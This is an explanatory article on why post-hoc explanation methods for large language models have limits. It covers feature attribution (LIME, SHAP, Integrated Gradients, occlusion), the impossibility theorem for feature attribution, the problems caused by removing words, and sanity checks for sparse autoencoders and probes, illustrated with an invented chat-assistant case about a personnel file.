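# Limits of post-hoc explanation methods for general-purpose large language models

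## What it means to explain a language model after it is built

Post-hoc explanation methods account for the behaviour of a machine-learning model after it has been trained. Developers first train the model to perform well, and someone then applies a separate tool to find out which parts of an input mattered, what happened inside the model, or what reasons it generates when prompted for them. The practice is part of the field of explainable AI and predates chat assistants. Its best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017, when a typical model sorted documents, images or patients into a handful of classes. People now apply these and newer methods to general-purpose large language models, which are not trained for one particular task and generate text in response to almost anything a user types.

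### What training rewards

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In the first and largest stage of training, a program runs the model over an enormous collection of text and compares its probabilities at each position with the token that actually followed. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7 and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process many times.

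After its initial training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on human feedback, in which people judge its answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) traces this development from early systems that counted short word sequences to ChatGPT and its successors.

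The training score does not depend at any stage on whether a person could follow the model's computation. Two sets of parameters that predict equally well earn the same score, even if one is much harder to understand. Human feedback comes closest to rewarding clarity, but raters see only the text of the answer, so it rewards clear prose. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that people ask for interpretability when the training objective leaves out something they care about in use. Lipton's example was a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law, although developers usually have no way to optimise directly for the last two.

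### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

Some early AI systems were easy to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. A neural network has no such list. Lipton divided responses to this problem into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what other information users can get from a model. A model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Post-hoc explanation is less demanding, and Lipton observed that it is the only kind humans can give, since people justify their decisions without knowing how their brains reached them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes the same distinction between how a model functions and how it behaved in a given case.

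A post-hoc explanation is usually defined as an account of a model's behaviour produced by a method applied after training. Tools that look inside a network count as post-hoc under this definition, although their aim is closer to what Lipton meant by transparency.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued against post-hoc explanation and in favor of inherently interpretable models, which developers constrain in form so that the explanation is what the model computes. One such model used three rules about age and past crimes, and it predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system widely used in American courts. Rudin described the common form of post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong in some cases, and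 a user who knows only that the two models agree 90% of the time can't tell which cases those are. Even when the outputs agree, the reasons may differ. For example, race correlates with both age and criminal record, so a rule about race may reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal record. The rule would then give a false account of how that model works.

This argument has two limits. First, a claim that a model is inherently interpretable must itself be checked, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) pointed out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Many researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word draws on the others, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on this. Second, a suitable interpretable model may not exist. Rudin's strongest cases involved tables of meaningful variables, and nobody has shown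 how to write a chat assistant as a short list of rules. In *Position*, which Rudin co-wrote, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but concede that there are no known designs for interpretable large language models and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Some researchers have nonetheless tried to train language models for interpretability. Post-hoc methods also have practical advantages. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, note that these methods cannot harm a model's performance and that they suit legal proceedings, where an explanation may be demanded only after the damage is done.

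### Four families of tools

An invented case shows how the tools differ. A manager pastes a short personnel file into a chat assistant and asks whether the employee is likely to leave within a year. The file is titled "Retention risk review" and records six years at the firm, a missed promotion in the spring, a ninety-minute commute and good performance ratings. The assistant replies that the employee is fairly likely to leave, and adds a page of reasons and advice.

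Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Some methods delete or replace pieces of the text and record how the output changes, while others use the network's internal derivatives. For the personnel file, such a method might return +0.5 for the missed promotion, +0.2 for the commute and −0.3 for the six years. A positive score means that the detail pushed the model towards the answer it gave.

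Attribution to training data looks for the documents from which the model learned to answer as it did. The strict version estimates how the output would differ if a document had been missing from training. A version that needs less computation retrieves similar documents instead. The tool in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) does this for OLMo, an open language model, by finding the documents in its training data that are most similar to a given output. The manager might get back a magazine column about quitting after a missed promotion. But a document can resemble an answer without having influenced it. There is little research on these methods. When Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, only 2% dealt with training data, compared with 18%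 for feature attribution.

Methods that read internal activity start with the long lists of numbers that a network computes to produce each token. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and researchers label each item by looking at the texts that activate it. An attribution graph also shows which items influenced which others in producing one output. Here the manager would see labels such as "career disappointment" and "resignation", perhaps with arrows from them to the word "likely".

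Self-explanations are a model's own statements of why it gave an answer. When asked for its reasons, the assistant might write that the missed promotion outweighs the long service. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues still list it among post-hoc methods because "post" refers to training, not to the answer. Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a chain of thought can be part of the answer's cause, because the model computes the answer from input that includes this text. Experiments are needed to determine whether the text affected a given answer.

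*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) presents highlighted words, a written rationale and a chain of thought side by side for a single fact-checking case, and treats them as partial views with different weaknesses. They help answer different questions, so an attribution score and a written rationale can disagree without either tool having malfunctioned. When they do disagree, a user who sees only one of them has a less complete explanation than it may appear.

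### From a class label to a page of text

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining classifiers and models that output a single number. To explain one prediction on a text, LIME removes words at random, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights in this sum serve as the explanation. LIME earned its reputation by exposing defects that were not visible in accuracy figures. In one case, a classifier told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

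A year later, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus a number for each feature. They used a result from game theory to find the only set of numbers that meets three conditions they considered desirable. The resulting method, SHAP, became the other standard tool.

Both methods need a number to explain, but a chat assistant returns prose. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses functions called scalarizers to turn text into a number. One scalarizer takes the probability of the original answer given an altered prompt. Others, for use when the model returns only text, measure how similar a new answer is to the old one. The choice of scalarizer can change the explanation. Suppose that deleting the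 missed promotion changes "likely" to "unlikely" and nothing else in the answer. A general measure of similarity could register almost no change, while a scalarizer that tests whether one text implies the other should catch the reversal. The number of queries is also a problem, because LIME by default queries the model thousands of times and exact SHAP needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. To reduce the number, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score whole sentences first and then split only those that merit closer analysis.

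Generated text also feeds on itself, since every token the model writes becomes input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". What accounts for "noir"? If the question is how the model predicted that token, the French words before it deserve much of the credit. If the question is where the meaning came from, the answer is "black". Nguyen ran one attribution method on 120 questions and found that, when every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier output took 29% of the total and the user's question 25%. To conclude from such a map that the prompt hardly mattered is an error that Nguyen names the self-attribution fallacy. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, warn of the opposite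 mistake, which is to tie each generated word straight to the prompt and lose the influence that passed through the words between. (Their graphs connect stretches of text, not internal features.)

Technical progress has been quick. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) holds a complete response fixed, including its reasoning, masks chosen words of the prompt, and divides the resulting change in the response's log-probability among those words. Words that count against the response can have negative scores, and the scores add up to the measured change. In tests with planted evidence, the method recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of that evidence than a strong earlier method. In the manager's case, a word's score for the full page would still mix its effect on the verdict with its effect on the advice. The heading "Retention risk review" might rank high merely because it made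 paragraphs about retention more probable. The method can score a chosen span of the page instead, but somebody has to decide which span matters.

That decision is hard to make in advance for a general-purpose model. A firm that commissions a classifier for staff turnover knows who will read the output and can decide what an explanation must do for them. The chat assistant's page has no fixed use. The manager may use it to argue for a pay rise, or to keep the employee off an expensive training course. A lawyer may later want to know whether age played a part. Lipton asked anyone offering a post-hoc explanation to set a clear objective and show that the explanation meets it. Herrera (2025) argues in *Making Sense of the Unsensible* that language models need different explanations for different audiences, such as attribution scores for a developer tracing a fault or an analogy for a patient.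 The developers of a chat assistant cannot list all those audiences beforehand.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what actually produced the model's output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to its reader. Researchers had often conflated the two.

The personnel file shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose that deleting the missed promotion leaves the assistant's verdict unchanged, while deleting the heading "Retention risk review" changes it to "unlikely". A written rationale about the missed promotion is then plausible but unfaithful. A feature attribution that puts nearly all the weight on the heading is faithful, though the manager may well conclude that the tool is broken. A vote among managers would pick the wrong explanation, because recognising the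 right one would require them to understand the model already. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of any measurement of faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users' success at a task is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. In their thought experiment, a tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Their worst case may be a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score for the real one. Language models make this mistake more likely, because their training on human feedback favours text that people find convincing.

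Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They suggested asking for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough. This partly answers Rudin's objection, since an explanation that fails on a tenth of cases is much less dangerous if its users know which cases those are.

A faithful explanation may still not be enough. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that readers interpret highlighted words as if a person had given them as reasons. A manager who sees "six years" highlighted may think of loyalty, but nothing in the score indicates loyalty. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that an explanation can be correct but too coarse to be useful. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues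 (2026) go further and define understanding by what people can do with a system, such as change one entry and predict the effect.

Each of these tools should be judged on whether it correctly identifies what produced the output, and whether an accurate account would explain the output to the person who needs an explanation. The manager who learns that the heading determined the output can delete it and ask again. An employee who lost a place on a training course because of that heading has grounds for a complaint, provided someone tells them about it. An accurate list of four hundred active dictionary items might help an engineer, but it would give the manager and the employee nothing to act on.

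## Mathematical limits on scoring the parts of an input

The meaning of a feature attribution score depends on how the method computes it. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts occlusion, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the most widely used methods. All four can be applied to text, but they can give conflicting scores for the same model and input.

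### Four ways to compute a score

Occlusion removes one part of the input, runs the model again and records the difference. The score of part i is f(whole input) − f(input without part i), where f is the number to explain, such as the probability that the chat assistant calls the employee likely to leave. A file with ten parts needs eleven runs. Occlusion can miss parts that have the same effect alone as together. Suppose this probability is 0.7 when the personnel file contains the heading "Retention risk review", the missed promotion or both, and 0.2 when it contains neither. If a file contains both, deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.7, so occlusion gives each a score of 0, even though together they raise the probability by 0.5.

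LIME can detect this because it removes several parts at once before fitting its weighted sum. If it gives equal weight to the four possible versions of this file, the best-fitting sum starts at 0.325 and adds 0.25 for each of the two parts present. The fit is approximate, giving 0.825 for the full file when the model's actual figure is 0.7. LIME normally gives more weight to copies close to the original, which would bring both scores nearer to 0, so the explanation depends partly on a setting that its reader may never see.

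SHAP imagines adding the parts to an empty input one at a time. A part's score is the average change in f when that part arrives, taken over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

Here d is the number of parts, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out part i. The term f(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present, and w(S) is the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before i. In the example, whichever of the two parts is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets a score of 0.25. The scores add up to the full difference of 0.5, but deleting only the heading would leave the probability unchanged, not lower it by 0.25. Twenty parts form more than a million groups, so software estimates the scores from a sample.

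Integrated Gradients uses the network's internal derivatives instead of deleting anything. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method starts from a baseline, moves the embeddings in a straight line to their actual values, and adds up how steeply the output responds along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In this formula, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding. For text, the baseline is often a set of all-zero embeddings, and the points between it and the input don't correspond to actual words. Nguyen's test on 120 questions used this method and baseline. The markers that format a chat received 36% of the total score, and much of that went to the marker that opens the sequence, which has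 no content. The method needs access to the model's internals and dozens or hundreds of passes through the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as computationally impractical for a model with a trillion parameters.

### Scoring sentences before words

MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores whole sentences first and reduces computation by using most of its model runs on the parts that seem to matter. For the larger models tested, it split the highest-scoring quarter of the sentences in a news article into phrases, or the single highest-scoring sentence in a short question-answering passage into words. It then scored these smaller pieces and the remaining whole sentences again.

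MExGen can compute the scores by occlusion or by versions of LIME and SHAP that need less computation. Its version of LIME removes no more than three units at a time and runs the model about five to ten times per unit. Its version of SHAP varies only a unit and its near neighbours, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of exponentially.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen by deleting the highest-scoring text first, up to a fifth of the input, and measuring how far the model's output moved from the original. They compared MExGen with the standard SHAP software for long texts, which they allowed at least as many model runs. MExGen did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset with each of its three scoring rules. The largest gain was for Llama-3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answering questions about short passages.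 MExGen's version of SHAP scored 57.0 there, against 38.5 for the standard software. Plain occlusion scored 54.9, so most of the gain did not depend on the more elaborate formulas.

In the same experiment, the researchers also tested self-explanations by asking a model to rank the parts of an article by their importance to its summary. On one set of articles, Granite 3.3, another model with 8 billion parameters, scored 9.5 with its own ranking and 18.9 with MExGen's. On another set, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 13.5 with its own ranking and 14.1 with MExGen's. Newer models may therefore rank their inputs better than these did.

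In a separate survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought MExGen's scores explained the model better when it measured changes in the output by comparing texts, while 35% preferred the scores based on the model's probabilities. In the deletion tests, however, the probability-based scores held up best across different measures. The practitioners were judging plausibility, and their judgments did not match the effects measured in those tests.

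### The missing-word problem

These deletion tests are partly circular because MExGen also computes its scores by deleting text. If deletion disturbs a model in a way unrelated to the meaning of the missing words, the scores and the tests will share the error.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) raised this concern early for language. Erasing a word may leave a sentence unlike anything in the model's training data, and neural networks tend to give lower probabilities on unfamiliar inputs. If the output probability falls, the word could have mattered, or the sentence could just have become unfamiliar. The paper proposed replacing the word with many likely alternatives, chosen by another language model, and averaging the results.

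Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, gave a simple case in which the problem affects every explanation. Suppose someone trains a classifier to label single words as positive or negative, and then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a special "mask" token. Every explanation compares the prediction with the classifier's output for that token. The token never occurred in training, so that output depends largely on the random numbers with which training began. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned, but these scores also partly reflect those random numbers.

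Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same random words with each method and took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was less unusual for the model. Using the mask token, or blocking the model's attention to the missing words, worked best. Replacing the words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more. Averaging over likely replacements, the remedy proposed a year earlier, was also regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Loss of accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unusual the text is, because a fluent replacement can change what a sentence means, but the results show how much the method of removal can matter.

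The problem persists in newer models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared attribution methods on language models that write text one token at a time. Results were consistent across generators when the researchers replaced words with fluent generated text, but not when they replaced tokens in other ways. They considered familiar-looking inputs especially important for models used without further training on the task. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes systematic errors in LIME and SHAP from inputs with missing features. However, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no measurable benefit from filling gaps with words from BERT instead of dropping the text.

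Adding unfamiliar words to an input creates a similar difficulty. Tan and colleagues inserted an irrelevant word, such as "peach", into test texts in a pattern that matched the model's output, and found that LIME and SHAP tended to give such words importance. They counted this as an error by the explanation methods because they assumed the added word had not affected the model. But the word may affect a network even if the training data never used it that way, in which case some of the score would be accurate.

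Developers can train a model to cope with missing words, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did, but users of a finished chat assistant can't. Removing whole sentences probably does less damage than removing words, since the remaining text is still grammatical, but the gap may still carry information. A personnel file with no performance rating is still readable, for example, but the assistant might take the omission as a bad sign.

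### The impossibility theorem

A well-chosen baseline would not solve every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods can fail at the basic task of inferring from the scores how a model's output would respond to a change in a feature.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline (or the average output, if there are several baseline inputs):

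φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − f(baseline)

When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would receive if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and Integrated Gradients has them for sufficiently smooth models. Many users have taken these properties as a reason to trust the scores.

The result requires two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way within that range and continue as piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

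A model with one feature can show the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input be 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises in a straight line to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1, also reaching 1 at x = 1. Model C rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1. The table also shows what happens if each line continues to x = 1.1.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Attribution at x = 1 |
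|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

With only one feature, completeness means the attribution must equal f(1) − f(0). Integrated Gradients gets this value for model B by averaging a slope of 3 over the first half of the path and a slope of −1 over the second. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, but raising x increases the output of A and decreases the output of B. Model C gets an attribution of 0, although its output changes twice as fast as A's when x moves. A user who took a positive score to mean "more of this raises the output", or a zero to mean "this makes no difference", would be wrong about B and C.

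The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near the input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. They keep the behaviour near the input fixed and change the function further away until the difference from the baseline produces the required score.

Suppose a user must decide from the scores alone whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Let p be the user's lowest chance of being right across models whose output rises, and q the lowest chance across models whose output falls. The theorem is that p + q can't exceed 1. A user can reach that limit without the scores, by tossing a coin (p = q = 1/2) or by always answering "rises" (p = 1, q = 0), so the scores guarantee no improvement over guessing.

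In the personnel file, a score of +0.2 for the ninety-minute commute compares that commute with a baseline, perhaps a file that mentions no commute. The manager may want to know whether a sixty-minute commute would change the verdict, but cannot reliably infer this from the score, because the assistant's output at sixty minutes could be higher or lower than both of the outputs compared.

### How often the scores fail in practice

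A worst case can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. They studied the curves axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. These curves are too simple for the main theorem to apply, but with a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score still disagreed with the direction of the curve at x = 1 between a quarter and a half of the time.

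Their experiments used eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and the age of shellfish, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 examples. They tested the scores on two tasks. The first was to tell whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and the second was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the right answers by moving one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and watching the output.

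SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. The choice of baseline affected Integrated Gradients, but neither of the two baselines tested was reliable. LIME and simple gradients, which describe the model only near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The experiments included no text datasets or language models, so they support the theorem but don't measure how often attribution fails for a chat assistant.

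Later theory suggests that the complexity of the model is the underlying problem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the original prediction had left open. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general, but informative for functions whose slope and curvature are small. This qualifies the good results for gradients, because without a limit on how sharply the function bends, nobody can tell how small a change must be for the gradient to be correct. These proofs cover tabular data, and extending them to language would require a workable definition of a simple language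 model.

Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when the features are collinear, meaning that some can be predicted from others. Several models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one to the next. If a firm replaces its assistant with an equally accurate version, the order of the reasons given for the assistant's verdicts could change.

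### Querying the model directly

The theorem concerns what a user can conclude without knowing anything more about the model, but the methods may work much better on a particular model than on the worst in its class. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because all the common methods recover their behaviour exactly. It also requires features that can take more than a few values, so it does not cover a feature that records only whether a word is present. Occlusion directly measures the effect of deleting a word, which answers questions about deletion, subject to the missing-word problem, but not questions about rewording.

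Some modern language models also fall outside the theorem. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. This choice can change abruptly as Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, and the derivatives do not capture the jump. Nguyen found that the scores for one such model typically added up to a total that was off by 47%, even with 200 steps along the path. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the error to 17%. The method was therefore not complete, so the theorem did not strictly apply, although completeness would not have made the scores reliable. The rankings were still useful for deletion, since removing tokens in the order they gave beat a random order for 91% of the output tokens tested.

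Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. They calculate how many runs this takes if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Let L be that limit, δ the size of the range to search and ε the smallest change in output that matters. For a single feature, n random queries detect such a change with probability

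1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, five queries give a probability of about 92%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and for ten features it is roughly 20,000.

An earlier result for text supports searching directly for the answer to a precise question, which was more efficient than computing general-purpose scores and deriving the answer from them. Hase and colleagues looked for small sets of words that were enough on their own to preserve a classifier's prediction, and gave each method the same limit, typically 1,000 passes through the network. Trying random sets and keeping the best one beat LIME, which computes general-purpose scores, in nine of ten comparisons. A more systematic search did better still.

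For a chat assistant, making the goal precise is the hard part. The formula assumes numerical features and a single numerical output, and nobody has a useful limit on how fast a page of advice can change as a sentence in the prompt changes. Even for one output token, the ranking of prompt tokens depends on which number is explained. When Nguyen switched between the token's probability, the logarithm of that probability, and the raw score from which the model computes it, between 40% and 57% of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

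If the assistant writes a new page after each edit, the tester sees what the user would receive. But the page may also change by chance, because the assistant picks words partly at random, so the tester needs several runs before and after the edit. Someone must then decide which differences count. The manager who wonders about the commute can change ninety minutes to sixty, run the assistant a few times and compare the verdicts. A lawyer who wants to know whether age affected the advice must choose which mentions and hints of age to change, and define what would make one page of advice worse for the employee than another.

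## Experiments on tools that read a model's internals

Altering a prompt shows how the output changes, but not how the model computes it. Some post-hoc tools therefore analyze the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Anyone with the model's files can print these numbers, but they are hard to interpret because a single number usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A common explanation, known as the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts, or features, than it has numbers to represent them with. Under this hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap.

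### Sparse autoencoders and their random controls

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping features. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … = Σ zⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction, one item in the learned dictionary, and zⱼ is how strongly that item is active. Training minimises

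‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, the sum of the zⱼ penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. For the word "likely" in the assistant's verdict on the employee, an invented result might be 3 × d₄₁₂ + 1.5 × d₉₀₇₇, with every other item at zero.

Researchers label the items only after training. Item 412, for example, might be labeled "career disappointment". Some critics object that this imposes human categories on the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training does not reward items for being easy to label. A label that predicts when an item is active may still describe something that only accompanies what the item does. Automatic labels also tend to be too broad, according to *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*.

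Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore began with artificial activations built from features they had chosen. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 features from a set of 3,200 random directions. The researchers trained four leading autoencoder designs on this data and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

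When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as a fairly good reconstruction, but they recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, where a close match means a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9%. It limits the number of active items for each input, while BatchTopK applies its limit across a batch of inputs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit leaves training less room to find other ways of rebuilding the activations. TopK's success also shows that the data contained enough information to find the features.

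The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. This is a serious weakness because the feature someone most needs to find, such as one that responds to hints of the employee's age, may be rare. The percentages do not carry over to language models, since real activations may have more structure than sums of random directions, but they show that a largely wrong dictionary can still reconstruct activations well.

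Korznikov and colleagues compared autoencoders fully trained on real activations with versions that had random parts. One version kept the dictionary directions at random values and trained the rest. Another kept the encoder's weights random, so the texts that activate each item were largely fixed before training. A "soft-frozen" version let the directions move during training but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. The main tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model.

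| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability (automated score for labels) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing (how well single items match known concepts) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (how precisely items can change the model's output) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The controls were not wholly random, since training still adjusted the rest of each autoencoder, and the directions in the soft-frozen version could still move considerably. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with an initially unrelated concept. Good scores for the soft-frozen version could therefore reflect some real learning.

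Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures cannot establish that a sparse autoencoder has found meaningful features, though they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing. They suggest routinely comparing autoencoders with the random versions. A high interpretability score for the label "career disappointment" is therefore weak evidence about the assistant, because labels from a partly random dictionary score nearly as well.

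### Explanations of untrained networks

Another control is to randomise the model and keep the tool unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis made many comparisons and did not correct for the number that would succeed by chance.

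The paper's equivalent of the salmon is a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations between those averages and the sentence's sentiment. Several combinations of layer and direction passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences with some success.

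The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect the correlations to survive it. Probing raises a harder problem, because even a random network turns different words into different numbers, and a probe can learn to recognise the numbers that come from a word like "awful". The probe then detects real information about the text, but this is not evidence that the network computes sentiment. The paper cites similar work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights.

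*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which explanations fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as the choice of sample or random seed.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, as a list of important words would if the network relied on word order.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
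- Mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers measure whether a probe can read sentiment, for example, and report that the network uses it.

The BERT demonstration involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Ordinary statistics can deal with much of this. The paper presents non-identifiability as the deeper problem and traces it to underspecification and overdetermination.

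Underspecification means that the observations are compatible with more than one explanation. Suppose that every file in a dataset that mentions a missed promotion also mentions low morale. A dictionary with a single item for the pair can then reconstruct the activations as well as one with two separate items, and researchers cannot tell from the data which one matches the network. Underspecification mainly affects probes, feature attribution and sparse autoencoders.

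Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the same output. Suppose the heading "Retention risk review" and the missed promotion each lead to the verdict "likely" by a separate internal route. One researcher could isolate the heading's route, another the promotion's, and both would reproduce the verdict. Each could then publish a diagram that passes this test but omits the other route. Blocking only one route leaves the verdict unchanged, so a blocking test can miss that route's effect, just as occlusion can. This problem mainly affects methods that change a network's internals and observe the result, although researchers introduced many of those methods to get beyond correlation.

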